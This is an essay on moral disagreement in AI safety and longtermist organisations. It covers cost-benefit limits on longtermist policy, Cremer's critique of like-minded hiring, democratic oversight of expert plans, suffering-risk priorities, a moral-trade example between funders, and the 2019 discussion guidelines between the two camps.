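Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund projects such as refuges according to citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount they would give to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it assessed a rule on access to buildings. It noted that people who don't use wheelchairs would need to value wheelchair access at only pennies each for the benefits to justify the cost. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend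 $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Longtermists are free to campaign to raise that figure, much as environmentalists changed what people would pay for nature. Shulman and Thornley don't think longtermists should lobby for spending beyond what citizens would pay, even in private.

They want longtermists to commit to this limit in advance. Otherwise people may fear that longtermists in power would burden the present generation, and may shut them out of policy altogether, which would leave both sides worse off. The adviser in the ministry could follow the same rule, believing whatever she liked about the far future as long as her recommendations passed a test based on voters' own preferences.

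Shulman and Thornley add that longtermists would lose little, because this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The best measures would pass the test, and each measure makes the next less useful. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Halving either chance reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

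That is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but a strong longtermist wouldn't call the last quarter of a percentage point small. If 10 trillion future lives are at stake, it equals 25 billion lives. Accepting the limit is therefore a real concession for her, and she would need a reason to make it, such as respect for her fellow citizens or fear of a backlash.

Ord also objected that cost-benefit analysis might sway civil servants but would bore or repel many of the people it is meant to protect, and would have little influence on voters and politicians. He added that, on many moral views, it is especially bad for one generation to end humanity. Someone moved by Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between the generations can feel this strongly without estimating how many people might live in the future. Thornley replied that the cost-benefit test is meant to determine which measures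 governments should fund, and that campaigners can also use longtermist arguments if these help get the measures funded. That seems to settle most of the disagreement. Ord's point about generations also suggests that the calculation leaves out part of ordinary morality, which includes care for grandchildren as well as a wish to stay alive.

The arithmetic also works best for a large, rich country. Ord pointed out that Britain has a fifth of America's population and thought its government valued a life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the same package would be worth only a twenty-fifth as much to Britain. Even the most generous estimate, $20 of benefit per dollar spent, would fall to 80 cents. Thornley suggested that countries could share the cost. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they would benefit everyone.

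### An agreement that might not last

MacAskill doubted that the field should rely on this overlap. Replying to Alexander's post, he agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he thought any agreement between longtermists and others about what to do could easily break down as more money arrived or the evidence changed.

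He preferred promoting goals to promoting means. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, some may eat less beef and more chicken, which doesn't help chickens. Similarly, people who join AI safety because AI might kill them soon may leave if AI progress slows. Others may decide that well-behaved AI would give people alive today long and blissful lives, judge the danger small in comparison, and want AI built faster. A field focused only on extinction may also neglect the risk that people keep control of AI and use it to entrench bad values permanently. MacAskill thinks a large share of the future's expected value is lost this way.

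Nanda answered that people have to accept the arguments about AI to work on AI risk, whatever they think about future generations, and that longtermism matters little once they accept those arguments. He thought very few people believe in the danger but decline to work on it because they don't care about future people. He worried more about people who believe in the danger but stay away because they have heard it presented as an abstract philosophical problem about 10³⁰ future people.

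Nanda's answer is persuasive for recruiting researchers. MacAskill's worry is stronger for a director who will serve for ten years, because she will have to decide what the organisation does when the forecasts change. But MacAskill also concedes that strong longtermism recommends the same actions as the weaker form most of the time, at least for now, which is partly why he prefers to promote the weaker form.

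Alexander preferred to talk about "existential risk" without bringing in the far future, but the term's definition includes the far future, so a war that killed 5 billion people might not qualify if the survivors could eventually rebuild. "Imminent human extinction" would fit his argument better.

The ambiguity also affects the calculation. Ord's 10 percent is an estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a chance of mass death. Some of that 10 percent presumably covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of events.

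### Whether AI should come first

Ordinary morality could support a large effort on AI without ranking AI above everything else. Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, responded to Alexander and Nanda by estimating what it costs to save one life among people alive today:

| Cause | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare (per equivalent of a human life) | $450 |
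| Catastrophic pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bed nets | $4,500 |

For AI, he assumed that spending $100 million a year for thirty years would lower the risk to 8 billion people from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. On those assumptions, $3 billion would save an expected 8 million lives.

AI has the lowest cost per life saved, which appears to support Alexander. But Lifland thought these estimates could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred, so he regarded the causes as roughly equal. One commenter added that the first billion dollars spent on a problem does the most good, and that later donations might achieve ten to a hundred times less. AI would then cost between $3,750 and $37,500 per life saved, and bed nets would be about as good or much better. Another commenter noted that many people alive today will die of other causes before the century ends, so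 the figures overstate how many of them the work could save.

Yglesias replied to Lifland that prioritising is "a little bit fake". He writes what he usefully can about AI, and more columns would only bore his readers. He also gives 10 percent of his subscription revenue to global health, and neither activity interferes with the other. He was fairly sure that somebody who needed another $75 million for a plan with a high probability of averting extinction could get it. This is reasonable thinking for a columnist, but a grantmaker is paid to choose between proposals when there isn't enough money for all of them.

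Alexander replied under Lifland's post that normal people don't reason like this. He argued that someone who could either help prevent the death of everyone she loves or get chickens bigger cages wouldn't consult a table to decide. He also thought that a dozen other awkward questions, such as whether human extinction would be good for animals, could change the ranking as easily as longtermism could. His own view rested on an intuition that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

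Lifland pointed out that Alexander's original post hadn't mentioned this intuition, and thought it more honest to mention it when asking people to work on these risks. As Ord suggested, many people who have never heard of longtermism may share the intuition. But two directors who share it could still disagree about how much worse extinction is, and so split a budget between AI and nuclear war very differently.

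## The case against value homogeneity

An organisation that hires only people with the same moral views can avoid arguments over matters such as how to split a budget, but several critics think this has drawbacks. Some worry that like-minded people will fail to notice their own mistakes. Others object that people who act for all of humanity shouldn't all share one moral outlook, even if they make few mistakes.

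### How agreement could hide mistakes

In 2020, existential risk researcher Carla Zoe Cremer described how a preference for like-minded colleagues could damage effective altruism. People who want to do as much good as possible with each dollar don't want to keep debating whether the scientific method works. Colleagues who already agree get more done, so choosing them makes sense in the short run.

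Leaders of the central organisations choose priorities, staff and grantees, and their preference for people who think as they do narrows the whole community. Staff move between these organisations, sometimes from a funder to a group that it funds. Newcomers notice what sort of person succeeds, so those who resemble that person apply for jobs and others drift away.

As the group becomes more homogeneous, its members stop noticing some of their assumptions. Cremer called an assumption "mute" if its holder doesn't realise it is one, and "implicit" if the holder knows of alternatives but has never properly examined them. Her possible examples included faith in technical fixes and the beliefs that technological progress is valuable and that intelligence is supremely useful.

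Members may still object, but Cremer thought the movement admired intelligence so much that objecting was risky. When a leader's decision puzzles a member, colleagues may assume that the member hasn't understood it, rather than that the leader is wrong. They still welcome small disagreements, which reassure everyone that the group is open to criticism. People with deeper objections keep quiet for fear of losing respect or funding, or they leave. Outside critics can't easily replace them, because the group will investigate an outsider's objection only if an influential member finds it plausible. The leaders therefore hear less about their mistakes and go on choosing people like themselves.

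A hypothetical grant panel illustrates the harm this could do. Each of its five members misses an ordinary flaw in a proposal 30 percent of the time. If they miss flaws independently, all five will miss the same one about once in 400 cases (0.3⁵). But if an assumption they all share hides one flaw in every five, the panel will miss about 20 percent of flaws, and adding members who share the assumption won't help. Replacing one member with an outsider who doesn't share it cuts the rate to about 10 percent, even if she misses half of all flaws. If the other members dismiss half of her objections, the rate rises to about 15 percent.

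Cremer's evidence was her own experience of the movement from 2015 to 2020 and conversations with people who had similar worries. She was fairly confident in the mechanism but didn't know how strong it was, and she asked for research on this. She also accepted that too much variety can make a group dysfunctional.

Three years later ConcernedEAs, the group that complained about "EA orthodoxy", proposed remedies in *What actually is “value-alignment”?*. The group argued that organisations should deliberately hire some people with unorthodox views, because a sincere dissenter argues the other side better than a believer pretending to disagree. It also argued that they should judge candidates' expertise separately from their agreement with the movement, and sometimes choose an expert over a prominent insider for more senior research jobs. The post is weak as independent confirmation because the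 group borrowed some of its reforms from Cremer and was observing the same community.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a similar separation from universities. Researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem. This freed them from academia's burdens, but they may also have lost some of its strengths, presumably including criticism from strangers who don't control their funding.

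### Acting for everyone from one outlook

A group could correct all its factual mistakes and still lack the right to decide for everyone else. Cremer and Kemp (2024) make this complaint about the study of existential risk in *Democratising Risk*. They think a "Techno-Utopian Approach" dominates the field. It combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total wellbeing, and transhumanism, which values moving beyond the present human form. The field's original definition of existential catastrophe includes failing to reach technological maturity. Under that definition, if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

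Cremer and Kemp admit that an unusual view can be right, but they object to giving a small, unrepresentative group so much influence over what happens to everyone. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. They argue that the field's scholars influence decisions as well as explore ideas, noting that the UN Secretary-General has used the field's ideas in a report and that a think tank has passed the scholars' policy advice to the British government.

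They concede that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, but expect them to disagree beyond that. Their main AI example is Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which recommends research on aligned artificial general intelligence instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. A transhumanist may see slower progress as a danger in itself, while others see the danger in faster progress.

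This example is ambiguous, because Cremer and Kemp also suggest that people in the field may believe nobody can stop a powerful technology. That is a factual belief, and a utilitarian who thought a ban would work might support one. People who want to stop or slow AI have also become easier to find. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, for example, mentions the activist group PauseAI and a protest called Stop the AI Race.

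In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made the related complaint that the prevailing technical agenda couldn't deal with the dangers of advanced AI. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar describes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as placing an AI system within the wider social systems it belongs to. An organisation could largely meet this demand by hiring sociologists and lawyers, even if they were all longtermists.

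Moral views can also reach governments mixed in with technical advice. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and methods. Web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and keeps reading the forums' papers on safety. They think the members' culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". If they are right, a minister who asks such a person for a forecast may not notice that it also contains moral views. The paper describes how the community forms and spreads its ideas, but it doesn't show that the community's forecasts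 are worse than anyone else's.

How narrow the field looks also depends on how one defines it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) sets out a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and notes that this conflicts with the habit of describing the field's goal in terms of catastrophic risks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The few that directly discussed existential risk fell into the smallest of eight categories.

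Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who come to the field for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who reject predictions of existential catastrophe to resist safety measures. They want the field to accommodate people with other motives without playing down existential risk.

The review's search ended in November 2023, left out the online forums, and included the term "robust", which appears in many ordinary machine-learning papers. The review is good evidence that people do many kinds of safety research. It provides much less evidence about the moral views of those who hand out the money, who are the people Cremer and Kemp worry about.

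### Whether the disagreement has to be moral

The outsider on the grant panel helped because she didn't share an assumption the others held, but that assumption needn't have been moral. Most of the assumptions Cremer suspected are at least partly factual, such as those about how much technology or intelligence can achieve. Longtermists who disagree about these questions could correct one another without doubting longtermism. Amina, the invented board member with the unusual forecast, would challenge her board's AI grants more often than Daniel, who isn't a longtermist.

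This is a strong reply, but moral views also influence which facts people look for. Cremer and Kemp discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance as a protection against existential threats. A longtermist can object that an authoritarian state might take over the system. Someone who values privacy for its own sake would probably object immediately and start asking who watches whom, while the others might have asked that only eventually.

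An employer may also struggle to select for shared moral values without selecting for shared factual beliefs. If ConcernedEAs are right that the movement's orthodox views come as a package, a manager who hires people for their moral views will often get the factual beliefs too. To avoid this, the employer would have to seek out people who disagree about the facts.

If a team has a fixed goal, such as making it harder to steal an AI model, varied beliefs and skills could correct most of its mistakes even if its members share moral values. Cremer's argument is stronger where people are still choosing the goal, because a shared moral blind spot could remove an option before anyone collects evidence about it.

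### How big the tent should be

One reader of the ConcernedEAs post wondered how any organisation could accept criticism of its foundations. The reader compared this to asking the Catholic Church to accept that Jesus was not divine, but allowed that the comparison might be uncharitable. A church can reasonably want priests who believe in God, and a trade union can want organisers who believe in collective bargaining, so perhaps an AI safety organisation can be equally selective.

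Berg (2018), in *Effective Altruism*, asked how big a tent the effective altruism movement could have and still be distinct. In a big tent, people give in whatever way best promotes their own values. Berg imagines Beatriz, who supports reproductive rights in the United States, and Chuck, who supports his sister's organisation because it improves already good care in their wealthy town. If the movement approves of Beatriz because her giving serves her values, it has no reason to turn Chuck away. It could still reject cruel or careless donors, but its only other advice would be to pick the better of two charities with the same aim.

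Berg thinks effective altruism must stay a "little tent", a movement in which everyone tries to promote the impartial good, which gives equal weight to people near and far. Berg's reason is that this single standard lets members criticise one another's choices. Without it, a member could answer any criticism of a grant by saying that the grant served her own values.

This is nearly the opposite of Cremer's argument, since in this view agreement makes criticism possible. Both arguments could be right about different mistakes. Colleagues who share a standard can show one another that a project does little good by that standard, but they are badly placed to notice that the standard itself leaves something out.

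Berg also considered a medium tent, whose members all pursue the impartial good but disagree about what it includes. Francis, who thinks we have moral obligations only to humans, sends factory-farmed meat to famine victims. A colleague who cares about animals may think Francis has done harm. Berg doubted that the movement could draw a principled line between acceptable and unacceptable views of the good.

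An AI safety organisation has an easier problem than effective altruism because agreement on its mission can be enough. Berg remarks that the Red Cross may have no controversial philosophy but does have a cause, and "prevent catastrophes from AI" is also a cause. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. She and a longtermist could work for the same organisation. Even Berg's "little tent" includes some people who reject consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Berg also doesn't claim that effective altruism's view of the good is correct, only that the movement would lose its character without it.

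But some moral views would make a person unsuitable for the cause. Someone who thinks human extinction would be good shouldn't run an organisation that exists to prevent it. Worley argued in *EA is Insufficiently Value Neutral in Practice* that effective altruism should help people pursue whatever they think is good, and when a commenter asked whether that included "Effective Nazism", Worley said yes. Another commenter suggested a more sensible limit, which was to cooperate with a cause if you would rather give it a million dollars than burn the money.

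The fire test is a reasonable minimum standard for allies, but it is too weak for hiring a director. A funder of AI safety would rather have its budget spent on repairing hospital software than burned, but it wouldn't appoint a director who planned to spend the whole budget on hospitals. This gives the funder no reason to reject Daniel, who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of people now alive.

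Organisations should at least be open about what they require. Berg warned that a movement that looks broad from the outside but is narrow behind the scenes could make people feel used. In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, Lim points out that effective altruists claim to welcome many moral views, yet criticise donors who spend $40,000 or more on training a guide dog when $100 or less could prevent a case of blindness in a poor country. Lim replies that these donors may have different values, in which case they haven't made a mistake. Similarly, an employer that says it welcomes all moral views can't fairly treat a candidate's unusual priorities as poor reasoning, but it can tell her if the job requires certain priorities.

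The comparison with churches and unions does less to answer the complaint about legitimacy. A union speaks for its members, who can leave, but people can't opt out of a national AI policy or the effects of a company's decision to release a dangerous system. A defender of the present field might say that longtermists are specialising, as economists and priests do, and that other moral views have plenty of influence elsewhere. That defence seems fine for a private research group that publishes its reasoning and leaves others to decide, but it is much less convincing for a government adviser or the board of a company building advanced AI.

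### Oversight instead of hiring

Even so, varied hiring is a poor way to represent the public. If 10 percent of people hold a certain moral view, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that a board of five chosen at random from the population would include nobody who holds it. A randomly chosen assembly of 100 citizens would almost always include someone who does. Real boards are far from random, and one director from an unusual background has no mandate to speak for everyone who shares that background.

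Cremer and Kemp propose diversifying the field and democratising the evaluation of its policies. The second proposal doesn't require researchers to have varied values. An all-longtermist team could draft three plans for regulating AI and let an elected legislature or a citizens' assembly choose. This answers most of the complaint about legitimacy, because the people affected would have a say whatever the researchers believed.

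Letting an assembly choose among three plans wouldn't fully answer the objection, because whoever writes the plans also decides which options to leave out. If the team never considers a moratorium, the assembly may not think to ask for one. Judging by the models of delegation, overseers who know little about the subject are also likely to accept what the experts recommend. Cremer and Kemp ask who may put forward recommendations as well as who may choose between them. An assembly could commission plans from rival groups, or be given enough money and staff to develop its own. Either would probably do more for the public than adding one dissenter to the longtermist team.

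Oversight may do less about the errors that worried Cremer. A legislature can reject a plan that voters dislike, but it is unlikely to find a subtle flaw in a research agenda. To find such flaws, an organisation needs knowledgeable critics who see the work early and don't depend on the director's approval. They could be employees, or outsiders with secure funding.

### What would show the mechanism at work

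Surveys that find similar moral views throughout the movement don't show that Cremer is right, because people may have joined already agreeing, been persuaded by good arguments, or conformed. Researchers could ask new recruits about their moral and factual beliefs when they arrive and again every year. If Cremer is right, dissenters should leave sooner than colleagues who do equally good work, and the group should become more uniform over time. In the surveys she cited, the share of consequentialists dipped slightly and then rose between 2014 and 2019, but that record is too short and uneven to settle much.

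Selection would be fairly easy to test. A funder could have reviewers score the same proposal with two different cover letters, one full of the movement's vocabulary and one without it. A gap in the scores would suggest that reviewers reward familiarity as well as quality. To test whether critics hold back, an organisation could collect objections to its strategy both anonymously and under people's names. If the fundamental objections were mostly anonymous, Cremer's account of why people stay silent would be much more plausible.

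The hardest part of this case to show is that agreement leads to more uncorrected mistakes. A reform suggested by ConcernedEAs could help. Funders would discard the worst proposals, award part of the money by lottery among the rest, and compare the results with those of ordinary grants. If unorthodox projects that won the lottery did as well as the ones reviewers liked, the reviewers' preference for agreement would be causing the funder to miss good work. A funder could do this within a few years for projects with visible results, such as security tools or training courses. For research meant to prevent a catastrophe decades away, it might have to use a cruder measure, such as how long the organisation took to act on criticisms that it later accepted.

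## What a priority on suffering risks asks of colleagues

Colleagues who disagree about a forecast or a research method usually want the same outcome, but they may not if one of them gives priority to preventing suffering. AI safety organisations usually treat human survival as good. Some suffering-focused people doubt that it is, because they fear that if humanity survives and spreads into space, it will one day cause or allow more suffering than has ever existed. Both sides could sign a mission statement about reducing existential risk, even if one had extinction in mind and the other a permanent tyranny with many victims.

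### One forecast, opposite conclusions

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that humanity will very probably survive and that the future will then contain 10 trillion beings. Of these, 99 percent live happily and 1 percent, or 100 billion, suffer severely. Many people would call this future wonderful, but it contains suffering on the scale that defines an s-risk.

A director can fund one of two projects. The survival project raises the chance that humanity survives by one in a million. In expectation, it saves 8,000 people now alive and adds 9.9 million happy future lives, along with 100,000 lives of severe suffering. The suffering project has a one in a million chance of giving the 100 billion victims happy lives instead, so in expectation it turns 100,000 terrible lives into happy ones. Count each death prevented or happy life added as one point:

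| How the director counts | Survival project | Suffering project |
|---|---|---|
| Severe suffering and happiness count equally | +9,808,000 | +200,000 |
| Severe suffering counts 70 times as much as happiness | +2,908,000 | +7,100,000 |
| Deaths now and severe suffering count, future happy lives do not | −92,000 | +100,000 |

The director in the bottom row accepts every forecast and counts the lives of people alive today, but still regards the survival project as harmful. The director in the middle row thinks survival is good but still puts suffering first. On these numbers, a director puts suffering first once she gives it about 49 times the weight of happiness, and regards the survival project as harmful only at about 99 times. So a director who prioritizes s-risks may or may not think survival is good.

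The bottom row also assumes that only outcomes matter. Knutsson and Vinding complain that critics accuse too many suffering-focused views of favouring the destruction of the world. Someone can believe that nothing has positive value and also that killing people is wrong. Death may be bad for a person because she wants to live or because it cuts short her projects. Even on the strictest view, which aims only to minimise suffering, a person's life is worth continuing if she prevents enough suffering in others.

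That last argument gives life instrumental value, meaning value as a way of getting something else. The same reasoning applies to many other goods. Health and friendship help people keep doing difficult work, and political freedom lets them resist cruel governments, so a suffering-focused person may protect all of these as firmly as anyone else. But instrumental support depends on factual beliefs, so a colleague who values human survival only because it helps reduce suffering would stop valuing it if she became convinced that it increases suffering.

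Longtermists face this problem too. Knutsson and Vinding point out that traditional total utilitarianism could justify killing everyone to make room for a happier population, so colleagues of a strict total utilitarian might also want reassurance.

AI divides the two sides less than other threats do. A plague that killed everyone would end human expansion into space, and with it the risk of human-made suffering there. An AI system that killed everyone might expand into space itself and create huge numbers of digital minds, some of which might suffer. Both sides have reason to prevent that. A suffering-focused researcher would also worry about near misses, in which an AI system ends up with goals close to human ones but wrong in some terrible way, so she might want safety work to concentrate on the worst failures. Her views may also affect how fast she wants AI to advance.

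### What both camps can support

Baumann (2020) suggested in *Common ground for longtermists* that the two camps concentrate on what they both want if humanity survives. He worried that people discuss only their disagreements, become tribal and overlook projects that everyone would welcome.

The first shared project on his list is promoting values. He thinks both camps want people to be impartially altruistic and to care about all sentient beings, present and future, including animals and perhaps machines. Few people outside effective altruism hold all these views, so the camps could do a lot together to promote them.

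Both camps also want to avoid war between great powers, because such a war would make extinction, the collapse of civilisation and s-risks all more likely. They also want to make compromise easier. Baumann's example is cultured meat, which could spare animals without requiring anyone to change their diet. He thinks both camps would like careful moral reflection to guide the future instead of blind economic competition, and people to examine powerful technologies instead of rushing to build them. His main example is work on the safety and governance of transformative AI. He also mentions caution about settling space, and research into which problems deserve priority.

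His last area is politics. A cruel leader with advanced technology might establish a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could remove, and both camps have strong reasons to prevent this.

Much of this doesn't require longtermism. Daniel, the board member who cares about people alive now, would gladly help prevent a world war or a dictatorship. The agreement on values is weaker. Campaigners from both camps could persuade someone that future beings matter as much as present ones, but that person would still have to decide whether it is good to create more happy beings. Baumann acknowledges that the camps don't fully agree on which values are better. He also sets aside how much campaigns to change values can achieve, so his list shows which projects both camps would welcome, but not whether either should put more money into them.

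Baumann leaves extinction off the list because some suffering-focused views don't favour preventing it, but he is careful not to call work to prevent it uncooperative. Preventing a nuclear war could make the world more stable, which would also help to prevent s-risks. He adds a more exotic possibility, that an alien civilisation with worse values would settle the space humans left empty.

*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* compares the future to a lottery in which some tickets bring terrible suffering. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, and reducing s-risks is like improving the tickets we already have. People who disagree about preventing extinction can still agree on reducing s-risks.

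The essay recommends reducing s-risks through proxies, intermediate aims that people can measure and find motivating. Examples include more cooperation in society, safeguards against sadistic or vengeful leaders, and AI systems that don't cause disasters when a conflict escalates. People can work on a proxy without prioritizing s-risks, but someone has to notice when it stops serving its purpose, and that person does need to care about reducing s-risks.

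### A trade between two funders

Each camp can usually find a project it likes better than anything on a shared list. One answer to this problem is moral trade, in which people with different moral views each agree to do something the other values, so that both achieve more by their own standards than they would separately.

Suppose funder A wants to prevent extinction and funder B wants to prevent s-risks. Each can give one grant, either to its own project or to a joint one, such as research on preventing conflict between AI systems. A's own project is worth 10 points to A and minus 2 to B, because B thinks it makes s-risks slightly more likely. B's own project is worth 10 to B and nothing to A. Each grant to the joint project is worth 7 to A and 7 to B.

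| | B backs the joint project | B backs its own project |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the joint project** | A gets 14, B gets 14 | A gets 7, B gets 17 |
| **A backs its own project** | A gets 17, B gets 5 | A gets 10, B gets 8 |

Both funders prefer 14 points each to 10 and 8. But whatever B does, A gains 3 points by backing its own project, and B is in the same position. If both back their own projects, both end up worse off than if they had backed the joint project. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both funders already rate the joint project at 7, so discussing its merits again won't help. Each needs a reason to believe that the other will keep its word.

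They don't need complete trust. Suppose A always keeps its promises and is deciding whether to make this one. If the probability that B will also keep its promise is q, A expects

14q + 7(1 − q)

This is more than the 10 points A gets without a deal if q is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. B, in the same position, expects 14q + 5(1 − q), which is more than its 8 points without a deal if q is above one third. If the funders expect to deal with each other every year, even a less scrupulous one has reason to keep the deal. Cheating gains 3 points once, but if it ends the arrangement, A loses 4 points and B loses 6 in every later year.

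Trust doesn't make every deal worthwhile. If each grant to the joint project were worth only 4 points, backing it together would give each funder 8, and A would do better alone. Shared values would also help. If B held A's moral views, both could back A's project and get 20 points by A's measure, without needing promises. But A can't choose B's moral views, though it can earn a reputation for keeping its promises.

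A funder can also see where the other funder's grant went, but it is harder to tell whether a research director is keeping a promise to give both camps' concerns equal attention. Moral trade therefore works best when the parties exchange things they can check, such as money or published work.

### The 2019 bargain

In 2019, the two camps tried something similar with their public writing. The Effective Altruism Foundation worked on s-risks and was the main group promoting suffering reduction within effective altruism. It reported that the camps had collaborated little until 2018, even though both were interested in AI. It then worked with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy on a set of guidelines for each camp.

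Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* for suffering-focused writers. They worried that readers might try to cause human extinction, or sabotage efforts to prevent it, if they combined three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should maximise expected value by one's own lights whatever anyone else thinks, and that one should act on one's ideas even when they lead somewhere unconventional.

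Vollmer and colleagues already argued against ignoring other people's values, and they regarded acting on one's ideas as central to effective altruism. They therefore focused on the pessimistic belief about the future, and encouraged writers to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks without arguing that the future will be bad overall. They advised writers who did discuss whether it will be bad to include the best opposing arguments, promote compromise and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context.

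They expected this to help their own cause. An attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and might well increase suffering. Mistrust could also keep suffering-focused people out of AI alignment work. They hoped more trust would lead to regular research retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to large donors.

In return, Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* asked writers in the other camp to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still face a future with great suffering. It also asked them to say so when an argument assumes that it is valuable for many happy generations to exist, and suggested that they might discuss ways to reduce suffering on a vast scale with receptive audiences. Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours endorsed the guidelines, as did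 MacAskill and Ord.

Both documents tell writers to put honesty first if it conflicts with cooperation. They also state that people who commit or advocate serious violence in the name of doing good are not welcome in the community. This rule concerns conduct, so a person can follow it whatever she believes about the value of the future.

Under the bargain, Beckstead mainly wanted his readers to mention more possibilities, while Vollmer and colleagues wanted theirs to say less about one belief. The difference may be justified, since an essay on the dangers of extinction is unlikely to inspire anyone to cause it. But Knutsson objected that the guidelines discouraged people from writing favourably about a pessimistic view of the future, and he understood them to be binding on the foundation's staff and grantees. Most of the document is encouragement, and it allows researchers to circulate pessimistic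 work privately. Still, a writer paid by the foundation would have had a strong reason to follow its advice. The foundation later admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner.

Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation* describes a grant to the foundation of $1 million over two years, awarded in July 2019, the month Beckstead last updated his guidelines. Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators. Open Philanthropy was "ambivalent" about the foundation's previous work, and a major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share. The grant provided $500,000 a year, about half of the foundation's planned 2020 budget of $994,000. The foundation expected the guidelines to make large funders more interested in s-risks, and cited this grant as an example.

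Funders A and B had one grant each, so neither could dictate terms. Here, one side had far more money than the other. The foundation had its own reasons for the guidelines and may well have adopted them without a grant, since its authors thought many of the recommendations were worth following anyway. But an outsider can't easily tell how much a bargain like this reflects agreement and how much it reflects the money one side would lose by refusing.

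Keeping quiet about pessimism could also weaken trust inside organisations, because colleagues would no longer know who had doubts about human survival. In an essay on free speech that accompanies *A convergence of moral motivations*, Vinding argues that open disagreement corrects people's biases and that suppressing an idea can make it more attractive. He was discussing politics in general, but his reasoning also applies to an AI safety team, which can let people voice doubts about survival freely while forbidding sabotage.

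### Who should lead work on s-risks

An organisation devoted to s-risks has to decide whether its leaders must hold suffering-focused views or need only think that such outcomes are very bad and likely enough to be worth preventing.

Vollmer and colleagues give some support to the stricter requirement. They say most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive. The best case for prioritising s-risks therefore rests either on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people work on the problem. If it rests on the moral assumptions, a director who rejects them may gradually move the organisation towards other work.

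If the priority on suffering risks rests on how neglected they are, a director with other values might be a good choice for now. In the earlier table, a director who gives suffering and happiness equal weight would fund the suffering project only if it were about 49 times as likely to succeed as the survival project. That could be the case in a field that almost nobody has explored. It would become less likely as other funders paid for the best ideas, and she would then have reason to leave the field while a suffering-focused colleague carried on.

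This matters more because so few people make the decisions. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a fund whose three managers choose, by simple majority, the projects they think will do most to reduce s-risks. If two of them secretly cared more about preventing extinction, they could shift the fund's direction by favouring projects that served both aims, without making any single grant that looked improper.

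The opposing case is that people with many different moral views can share this priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* notes that avoiding the worst futures may be a top priority even for someone who is optimistic overall. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* adds that duty-based and virtue-based theories can support preventing disasters with vast numbers of victims. Vinding's own reasons for the priority include compassion, consistency, fairness, a desire for status, and a belief that all sentient beings are in some deep sense the same person. One man's motives don't prove that people who hold only one of them would agree with each other, but they suggest that an employer who tested for a particular moral theory would turn away some committed people.

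Much s-risk work also makes sense on other moral views. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Work with us* describes "safe Pareto improvements" as its main line of work on conflict between AI systems. Roughly, these are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off. A longtermist or a diplomat could easily support such changes.

As with projects to prevent extinction, directors who disagree about how much weight to give happiness will still rank s-risk projects in the same order, as long as the projects all turn terrible lives into happy ones.

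The ranking changes if a project reduces suffering by making the future smaller. Suppose a project has a one in a million chance of preventing humanity from ever settling space, so that the 10 trillion future beings never exist. In expectation, it prevents 100,000 lives of severe suffering and 9.9 million happy ones. The director in the bottom row of the table would rate it exactly as highly as the suffering project. The director in the middle row, who also puts suffering first, would reject it, as would most of the people whose cooperation the field needs. In this case, a director who gives some value to happy lives may be safer for the organisation than one who doesn't.

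The Center for Reducing Suffering, a small research organisation, has described the colleagues it wants in several ways. In *We’re hiring*, it asks for people who "give moral priority to reducing (extreme) suffering". The possible tasks range from developing a research agenda to improving payroll and donation processing, and the requirement is much easier to justify for the agenda than for the payroll. For a role in outreach and operations, it looks for someone who cares deeply about reducing suffering and enjoys working with minimal oversight. A general invitation from the Center mentions passion for its mission and familiarity with suffering-focused ethics, though a person can be familiar with these views without accepting them.

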